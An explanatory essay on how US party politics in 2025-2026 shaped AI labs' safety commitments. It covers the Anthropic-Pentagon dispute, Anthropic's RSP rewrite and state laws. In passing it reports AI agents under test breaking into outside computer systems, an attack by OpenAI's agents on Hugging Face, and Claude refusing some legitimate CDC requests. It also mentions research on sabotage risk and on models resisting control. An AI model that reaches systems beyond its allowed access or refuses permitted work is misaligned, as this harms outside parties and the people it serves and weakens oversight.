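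On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It required agencies to buy only language models that followed two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", its developer should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers.

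The order bound agencies and affected labs through their contracts. A company that broke the terms could lose its contract and have to pay to remove its model. Labs that didn't sell to the government had no duty to change anything, and even those that did could show compliance by disclosing documents such as the model's instructions and evaluation results.

Two labs published tests of political bias within four months. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political positions. OpenAI looked for five kinds of bias, including a chatbot presenting political opinions as its own and covering only one side of a dispute. It reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors.

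Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* followed in November. It used 1,350 pairs of requests that asked for the same task from opposing political positions, such as essays for and against a policy. Another version of Claude did the main grading, which assessed whether the two answers were equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

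The order may have given both companies a reason to publish, because they wanted federal business. They had other reasons too, since customers of both parties use their chatbots and Anthropic was answering David Sacks's accusations at the time. The work itself began before the order. Anthropic had trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, and Meta announced in April 2025 that it had reduced political bias in Llama 4.

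These evaluations are the best-documented work that labs published after a partisan demand from Washington, even if the order wasn't the only cause. They measure fairness in political answers, which has little to do with whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Still, if an order can require evidence of political neutrality before the government buys a model, a similar order could require evidence of tests for dangerous abilities.

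### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The administration's most serious conflict with a lab began with a contract. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

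In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. WFMD reported that Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, denied that the department wanted to use AI for either purpose. The Pentagon objected that a supplier shouldn't be able to decide what the military may lawfully do.

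The dispute then escalated quickly:

- January 9, 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include the "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.
- February 24: Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would either call Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop others from working with it, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude.
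- February 26: Amodei refused, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept.
- February 27: Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Hours later, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).
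- March 9: Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

The government's two threats were hard to reconcile. A supply chain risk is a supplier whose product might endanger national security, but invoking the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation during the case, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported. The final rulings also went in opposite directions. The ruling in Washington is summarized in National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026):

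| | California, August 27, 2026 | Washington, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk under the law | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does Anthropic qualify? | No | Yes, and bad intentions aren't necessary |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because of the contract dispute |
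| Result | Lin struck down the designation and the wider bans | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

The courts could reach different rulings on the designation without contradicting each other because they applied laws with different wording. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the law in her case, and thought the label should depend "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two courts did disagree about why the government acted.

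Lin found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing them. In its four-page written justification, the Pentagon complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". It kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, which Lin thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The appeals court pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal and that the Pentagon had wanted its business throughout.

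That history counts against a simple partisan explanation. The same Republican administration had given Anthropic the $200 million agreement months before the quarrel began, despite the company's reputation on the left, and Anthropic's refusal to change the terms clearly started the dispute. But the refusal alone doesn't explain the punishment. The Pentagon could have gone elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help it change suppliers. Trump instead told the entire government to stop using Claude and attacked the company in partisan terms. Politics may therefore explain the severity of the response better than it explains why the dispute began.

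President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump nominated both judges in the Washington majority. But a Republican president also nominated the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, so the judges' political backgrounds don't settle whether the rulings were partisan. Henderson warned that the government could now call any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials dislike. Anthropic's supporters in court included the libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

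On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had overlooked evidence of retaliation, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) called a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude, but the Washington ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

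### Permitted uses and safety research

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's permission to use a model in more ways. It never asked the company to run fewer tests, publish less research or spend less on keeping its models under control. Anthropic dropped most of its contractual restrictions during the negotiations, so federal pressure changed its terms of sale, but the court's account gives no sign that the pressure changed Anthropic's research.

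The two subjects overlap. Anthropic based its opposition to autonomous weapons on its knowledge of how Claude fails, which comes partly from safety testing. In the Washington ruling, the majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as "manipulating" the product. Labs use such training for safety, to stop models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

This training can inconvenience a government customer. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected Anthropic of bad intentions. Under the appeals court's reading, however, good intentions don't protect a supplier. A lab could respond by making a less restricted model for government, as Anthropic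 had already done with Claude Gov, and keeping its safeguards for everyone else. It could also weaken the safeguards for all its customers, though the case gives no evidence that any lab has.

Anthropic told the court in Washington that the punishment might cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The appeals court noted that the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. Anthropic could afford to refuse the clause because it had many other customers. A smaller lab that depended on defense work might have accepted it, and outsiders might never have known.

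### Model review and export controls

By spring 2026, the administration was considering requiring government review of models before release. Tom's Hardware reported in May that Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted the idea. The order Trump signed on June 2 made the review voluntary. Officials finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Without the framework, outsiders can't check whether a lab follows it or whether following it would change what the lab does.

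The administration also used binding powers. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the models went offline. The administration delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

Transformer describes the decision on Anthropic's models as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its findings had little influence. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. A lab facing such a process has more reason to cultivate the president's advisers than to run a better test, because the result may not affect the decision.

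Hostility toward Anthropic may have influenced the restrictions on its models, but it can't explain the delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's president was a large donor to a pro-Trump super PAC. More plausibly, the government acted against both companies because it was concerned about what their models could do.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies, including Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor what their frontier models can do and whether the models remain under control, during training and after release. They also agreed to pay for independent outside assessments and to have an independent committee of each company's board make sure that managers fix any problems,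 according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026).

The accord covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorized access to computer systems, so it is much closer to labs' work on catastrophic risk than the order against "woke AI" was. But companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it, since Trump described it only as "morally binding". The administration also hasn't said how it will monitor companies.

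The accord's practical effect is hard to measure because leading labs already did some of what it asks. Before the accord, OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards and let outside organizations test their models, and OpenAI had had a board committee on safety since 2024. If every company followed the accord, firms with weaker practices would probably have to change the most. Evidence of such change would have to come from what companies do after signing, such as a new audit or a delayed release that the company itself attributes to the accord.

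### Why an administration opposed to regulation acted

Trump's administration attacked AI regulation for more than a year before it asked for reviews and audits. The change has several plausible explanations, which don't all apply to the same decisions.

Mythos is the best explanation for the June order, because officials were already discussing a review in response to the model's abilities. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so that attack can't have prompted the order. It could have influenced the September accord, which came after a summer of alarming incidents. Members of Congress and AI executives were also calling for stronger safeguards by then, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

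Public opinion probably mattered too. The accord came five weeks before the midterms. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) cites a poll in which 79% of Americans considered AI safety more important than having the most advanced models. On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", to emphasize the technology's potential. That looks like an attempt to improve AI's image, and a public promise from the leading AI companies would serve the same purpose.

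A voluntary accord was also an easy alternative to legislation. Trump could tell worried voters that he had acted, while companies avoided fines and compulsory inspections. The accord would be a convenient argument against a stronger law, though it doesn't prove that he wanted to prevent one.

These events support part of the pressure view. Trump moved toward a popular position, even though he associated AI safety with the left. But in the accord, at least, he went only as far as the companies were willing to go. The binding steps were the export controls and the delay to GPT-5.6. They followed from officials' concerns about particular models, and there is little evidence that voters demanded them.

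In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. It was given 120 days to recommend policy on issues such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and how labs report breaches. Creating the force didn't impose any requirements, but its recommendations could become requirements.

### Republicans against federal preemption

House Republicans put a ten-year ban on most state AI rules into a budget bill, which the House passed in May 2025. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed the ban. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only opposing vote.

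Senators supported state regulation less strongly than the vote count suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort to block state laws, voted to remove his own proposal after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. The compromise would have shortened the ban to five years and protected some laws on children and artists. Many senators who voted with the majority could still support a narrower preemption law.

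State Republicans had campaigned against the ban. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop it, and 40 attorneys general from both parties signed a similar letter. Some wanted to protect children or musicians, while others objected to the federal government overriding the states. Few were defending tests of frontier models, but preserving the states' power to regulate AI also preserved their power to require such tests.

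Trump tried again without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a federal law to replace state AI rules, except those on child safety. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so labs still had to obey state laws unless a court or Congress intervened.

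### What the states require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Most of its requirements apply to developers that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The law gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. It also protects employees who report dangers.

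New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it about a week after Trump's December order, so the threat of a lawsuit didn't stop her. But she had negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

Illinois has regulated particular uses of AI. Since January 2026, employers there have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and a 2025 law prohibits therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions. Those duties fall mostly on businesses that use AI. The state's legislators also considered the two frontier AI bills on which OpenAI and some of its staff disagreed in 2026.

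State legislators' votes on AI safety bills were less partisan in New York than in California. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Democrats held 41 Senate seats and 103 Assembly seats, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican assembly members must have voted for it. California's Senate, which had 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8. That is close to a party-line vote, though the totals don't show how each member voted.

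Two laws with similar aims therefore received very different support from Republicans. New York's vote is evidence that a frontier AI law can still win votes from both parties when Democrats control the legislature and don't need Republican votes. But the vote came before the fight over preemption became a test of loyalty to Trump, so a similar bill may receive less support now.

State law has produced at least one clear change in a lab's documents. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with California's SB 53 and said the law was the reason. This explanation is credible because the law required the document. California can now penalize a large developer that breaks its published framework, which turns some of the company's promises into legal duties. But the law leaves most of the framework's content to the developer, so a lab can still reduce its obligations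 by promising less.

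## Whether politics changed the labs' safety commitments

Two months after Anthropic published its framework for California's law, it withdrew the best-known promise in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which was to pause when it couldn't make a model safe enough. The change took effect on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of the policy, and Anthropic gave an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one of its reasons. That summer, however, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work while President Trump opposed slowing AI down.

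Party politics is one possible cause of each change to the labs' safety commitments, and different causes should have left different evidence. If Anthropic dropped its promise because of competition, it would likely have kept the promise for cases where no competitor could overtake it. If it dropped the promise because of the administration's hostility, it would likely have started work on the change after that hostility began and removed whatever officials disliked.

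### The old promise to pause

In the RSP, Anthropic promised to protect a model with a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if the model reached a certain level of ability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set one threshold at the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. A model that reached this threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

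If Anthropic couldn't put those safeguards in place immediately, it had promised to take these steps:

1. Use temporary measures that gave the same level of protection, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network.
2. If those measures weren't good enough, withdraw the model and offer a less capable one. If the problem was security, delete the weights.
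3. Pause the training of any model that was at least as capable, until ASL-3 security was ready.

Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the second step. It left the safeguards for more dangerous models (ASL-4 and above) largely undefined, but ASL-4 security would have had to stop foreign governments from stealing the models' weights.

The promise also had an exception in a footnote. If another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

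In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, trace the history of this exception. The first RSP, from 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version, which took effect in October 2024. Joe Biden was still president and Trump had not yet won the election, so a hostile Republican administration can't explain that change.

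### What version 3.0 requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Many of the strictest safeguards are now in the second category.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model too dangerous for the available safeguards | Anthropic withdraws it or pauses training | Anthropic must delay only in two situations, which both depend on competitors |
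| ASL-3 safeguards | Required for models above the threshold | Still required |
| Security against theft by governments | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Plans for future safeguards | Higher ASLs, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of nonbinding goals |
| Public reports | Summaries when Anthropic releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |
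| Outside review of risk | Anthropic seeks expert advice | Compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information |

Anthropic must still delay a model in two situations, and only if the model is "highly capable". In version 3.0, that meant the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The first situation is when Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The second is when all its competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument and Anthropic can't match them.

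Suppose Anthropic and three other labs are about to build highly capable models. Two of the others can show that their models are safe, but the third can't. That one lab is enough to release Anthropic from both duties to delay, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful.

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards. The rewrite mainly changed written commitments about models that did not exist yet.

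One of the dropped commitments was closer to taking effect. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing dangerous goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold but acknowledged that it was becoming harder to be sure, according to its online change log (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

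Anthropic may therefore have been close to having to meet the obligation when it removed it. However, it was already doing part of the required work. It had promised a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day of that decision.

Later revisions strengthened the policy in some ways and weakened it in others. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. It also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that it consults on policy changes, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, the company states that it "would strongly consider pausing" even when the policy doesn't require it. But in the same version, it reduced guaranteed access to the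 complete Risk Reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people.

### Anthropic's explanation

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it gave three reasons that together made the old policy unworkable:

- **Ambiguous evidence:** Anthropic found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.
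- **The political climate:** Governments had acted slowly, and policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth. Discussion of safety had made little progress at the federal level.
- **Requirements that one company can't meet:** The research organization RAND had concluded that security against the most capable governments was not currently possible, and would probably need help from national security agencies.

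These reasons depend on each other. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had passed a dangerous threshold to persuade other companies and governments to require the same safeguards. Ambiguous evidence weakened that argument, and the US government was not eager to hear it. If Anthropic had then paused, it would have lost its position while other labs carried on.

Anthropic complained that the federal government had failed to make every lab take precautions. It did not name a party, an official or a threat, and it did not say that Republicans had pressed it to take fewer precautions.

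In the policy itself, Anthropic gave competition as its first reason. It reasoned that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported.

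Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, says politics played a smaller role. He says he had been pushing for the change since February 2025, mainly to correct flaws in the old design. The lack of interest in strong regulation disappointed him, but he had known about it for some time and denies that it prompted the rewrite.

Karnofsky's main complaint was that the old policy discouraged honest assessment. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop development, possibly for years. Everyone involved therefore had a reason to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he felt the pressure. This problem would have existed under any president, although a law that imposed the same pause on every lab would have made an honest answer less damaging to Anthropic.

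### Which reasons fit the changes

Competition is the explanation that best fits the new text. Anthropic kept a duty to delay for cases where delaying wouldn't let a less careful lab overtake it, as one would expect if it feared falling behind. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if it could adopt them at a similar cost.

The difficulty of measuring risk explains why Anthropic also replaced lists of required safeguards with a general demand for strong arguments in the rewrite, and why it has kept revising its definitions. It changed the threshold for automated AI research in April and July, and the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May. But uncertainty alone is a poor reason to drop a pause, because the old policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having passed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was safely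 below it.

None of the stated reasons fully explains why Anthropic dropped the duty to pause even for ASL-3. Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 and described the cost as reasonable. It could have promised to pause if they failed, without needing help from other labs or a government. Williams and Freund point out that it is now unclear what Anthropic would do if it couldn't meet the commitments it still makes on its own. A general wish for flexibility may explain the change better than politics does.

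Commercial motives could have contributed too. A company that may have to stop selling its best model is a riskier investment. Anthropic later raised $65 billion and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Its announcement doesn't mention investors, but companies seldom admit to this motive, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

California's safety law may also have encouraged Anthropic to weaken its voluntary promise, but this is less likely because Anthropic puts its legal duties in a separate document.

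Politics probably helped make the change possible more than it directly caused it. If Congress had required every lab to meet the same standards, Anthropic would have lost its main argument for dropping the pause. But Congress hadn't passed such a law under Biden either, so a Democratic president might not have prevented the change. The lack of a law mattered, but it is much less clear that party conflict was the reason Congress hadn't passed one.

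This is the best evidence for the backlash view's claim that labs need political cover for costly precautions, but it supports only the last part of that view's argument. The full argument also requires evidence that Congress failed to act because AI safety had become associated with Democrats.

Anthropic may also have used the political climate as a convenient justification. Williams and Freund argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for stronger rules than it has. In the same month as the rewrite, the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports regulation, which suggests it took the political problem seriously. But such a donation costs a lab much less than an open-ended pause.

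If the next Congress binds every lab to strict safeguards and Anthropic then restores a firm duty to pause, the company's explanation will look more credible. If Anthropic keeps its flexibility despite such a law, the political climate was probably a minor reason for dropping that duty.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Semafor reported the change as a dropped pledge. Futurism was harsher and suggested that Anthropic might be following its rivals. Critics had made similar accusations before version 3.0. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, appeared just before the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Two months earlier, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In the week before the release, it also stopped requiring ASL-3 security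 to protect against sophisticated insiders.

In Anthropic's defense, it always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the footnote made the pause conditional. But few readers would have expected the pause to depend on a footnote. In its October 2024 announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company called its refusal to train or release models without adequate safeguards its "core commitment". Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

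Williams and Freund initially disliked the rewrite, but came to a more favorable view. They compare three choices that Anthropic had:

- It could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which might have left it behind its competitors.
- It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came. That would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little to the danger.
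- It could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, as it did.

They prefer the third choice because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also value the Risk Reports, which explain why the company decided to proceed and cover some models that the public can't use. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Williams and Freund suggest relatively undemanding promises that Anthropic could have made, such as a minimum number of staff to work on its roadmap goals.

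Their argument is weaker if a promise can influence a company that might eventually break it. They think the old commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. A Risk Report that admits to high risk and defends the release anyway would attract less attention. The old policy also created pressure inside the company. Anthropic credits it with prompting the development of classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

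### The Pentagon's ultimatum came on the same day

Version 3.0 took effect on the day that Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's contract terms. The timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic gave up its promise under pressure.

The document's history makes this unlikely. Karnofsky began pushing for the change about five months before the Pentagon awarded Anthropic its $200 million agreement, and well before the two sides began arguing about "all lawful uses". The rewrite also met none of the Pentagon's demands, because Anthropic sets the permitted uses of Claude in its usage policy and contracts, not in the RSP. Two days after Anthropic published the new version, Amodei refused Hegseth's terms, which a company trying to please Hegseth would be unlikely to do.

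A weaker connection is still possible. The old policy could have required Anthropic to withdraw a model that the military was using, which the military might have disliked if it was worried about depending on its supplier. Anthropic may also have considered the dispute when it chose a publication date. The dates alone can't show whether either of these happened, though internal drafts or messages could.

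Karnofsky's dates make the quarrel with the Pentagon a poor explanation for the change. A broader political influence is still possible, because he began pushing for the change a month after Trump took office.

### The other labs' frameworks

Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which were on better terms with the White House, made their safeguards depend on competitors about a year before Anthropic's version 3.0. This is evidence that the administration's hostility toward Anthropic did not cause the rewrite.

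In the Frontier Safety Framework it published in February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It argued that some precautions do little for society unless everyone takes them, which is close to Anthropic's later argument. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for and gave more attention to models that might resist human control.

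OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce any adjustment and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the catastrophic risks covered by the framework and left it to other company policies.

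Meta and xAI, by contrast, had few safety commitments to weaken. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, both joined other companies in promising to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published one that month, saying it would stop developing a model if it couldn't reduce a "critical" risk. xAI published a draft at about the same time and a fuller version in August, which set numerical limits, including one that allowed a model to lie in just under half of the cases in a test of honesty. The companies made their promise before the 2024 election, so the change of president can't explain why they wrote the frameworks.

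These comparisons suggest that competition explains the changes in the labs' safety commitments better than a political quarrel with one company does. OpenAI and Anthropic had very different relations with the White House, yet both allowed themselves to relax their safeguards if a competitor was less careful. But every American lab worked under the same federal government, so the comparison can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of having no federal AI safety law.

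Labs may also copy one another. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first RSP, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. Williams and Freund worry that these companies will now use version 3.0 of the RSP as an excuse to drop promises without publishing more about their risks. One lab's response to politics could then spread to labs that had faced no political pressure.

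### The pauses of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached computer systems outside the companies. Both companies paused some of their work in response, and OpenAI shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions changed training and releases, so they are closer to daily safety practice than policy wording is.

Anthropic paused some work only months after dropping its general commitment to pause. Karnofsky had doubted that a written policy would lead any frontier lab to slow down significantly on its own. That summer's events don't prove him wrong, since both companies were responding to incidents and neither stopped all development. But they show that a lab's written promises can be a poor guide to what it will do. Anyone who had judged Anthropic only by version 3.0 might have expected it to take fewer precautions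 that year than it did.

Labs began publicly announced pauses in July, while Trump opposed slowing down. This doesn't fit a simple account in which labs retreated from safety to follow his position. The White House accord can't have caused those pauses, because it came only at the end of September.

The incidents are the most natural explanation for the pauses. The companies paused work after their agents had reached outside systems, and some of that work carried the same kind of risk. A lab whose agent breaks into another company's computers may also face lawsuits or prosecution under ordinary hacking laws. Managers would have had reason to stop and investigate even if AI safety had not been a political issue.

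Public concern was also high, which makes it harder to separate the causes. The companies knew that another incident would bring more bad publicity and perhaps stricter laws. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September added to the attention. In 2026, an incident that a company might have fixed quietly when few people worried about AI could embarrass it in front of voters, customers and its own staff.

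A short pause in some work may set a lab back a few weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic lost less ground to each other because both were pausing. Shelving a model gives competitors an opportunity to win customers, so OpenAI's decision to withhold one was stronger evidence that it took the risk seriously than another public statement would have been. OpenAI could still have been protecting its business, since another incident might have hurt it more than losing a release.

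Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was one of the calls for slower development that followed Coxon's resignation. In February, Anthropic had decided to stop promising to pause alone. Shortly before that decision, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow development without help from regulators, Semafor reported. A call for the whole industry to slow down is consistent with that position, and it requires less of Anthropic than a promise to stop first.

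One could separate the effect of the incidents from that of public concern by comparing the labs that had incidents with labs that faced the same public but had none. The incidents would be the better explanation if the other labs kept working as before, but public concern or fear of regulation would look more important if they also paused. The length of each pause would also help. A lab that resumed as soon as it had repaired a faulty test environment was probably dealing with a technical problem. New restrictions that stayed in place after October, when the repairs were finished and the election was over, would be better evidence of a lasting change in how the lab worked.

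## Safety teams and published safety research

Party politics could weaken a lab's safety work without anyone rewriting a policy. Managers could close a team, leave jobs unfilled, or move researchers to subjects that officials prefer. Outsiders learn about some of this from departing staff, job postings and papers. But the large American labs don't publish how many people work on safety, and most counts of their papers are too small to show anything but a drastic change.

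### How many people work on safety

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson estimated that about 373 people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Olson called this a "rough estimate". Her column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, described the labs' spending on safety jobs as tiny next to what they spend on making models more powerful.

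Mentat objects that the estimate never defines a safety job, and the definition can greatly change the total. In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. If Olson's estimate left them out, adding them all would raise it by 40%. There is a good case for counting the security engineers, because they help stop thieves from copying a dangerous model, but a weaker case for counting engineers who keep Claude online.

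The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tried to solve this problem with a definition. It asked companies how many full-time researchers and engineers they had on teams that mainly do technical safety research. Its examples of such research included interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and testing for dangerous abilities. It asked companies to count each person once, under their main team.

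In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic named their safety teams without giving their size. The Chinese company Z.ai was the only one to give a number, reporting 20 to 30 people. It was again the only one in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), where it reported "10+". The lower figure doesn't show that Z.ai cut staff, because the 2025 figure covered its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, while the 2026 figure covered only its safety center.

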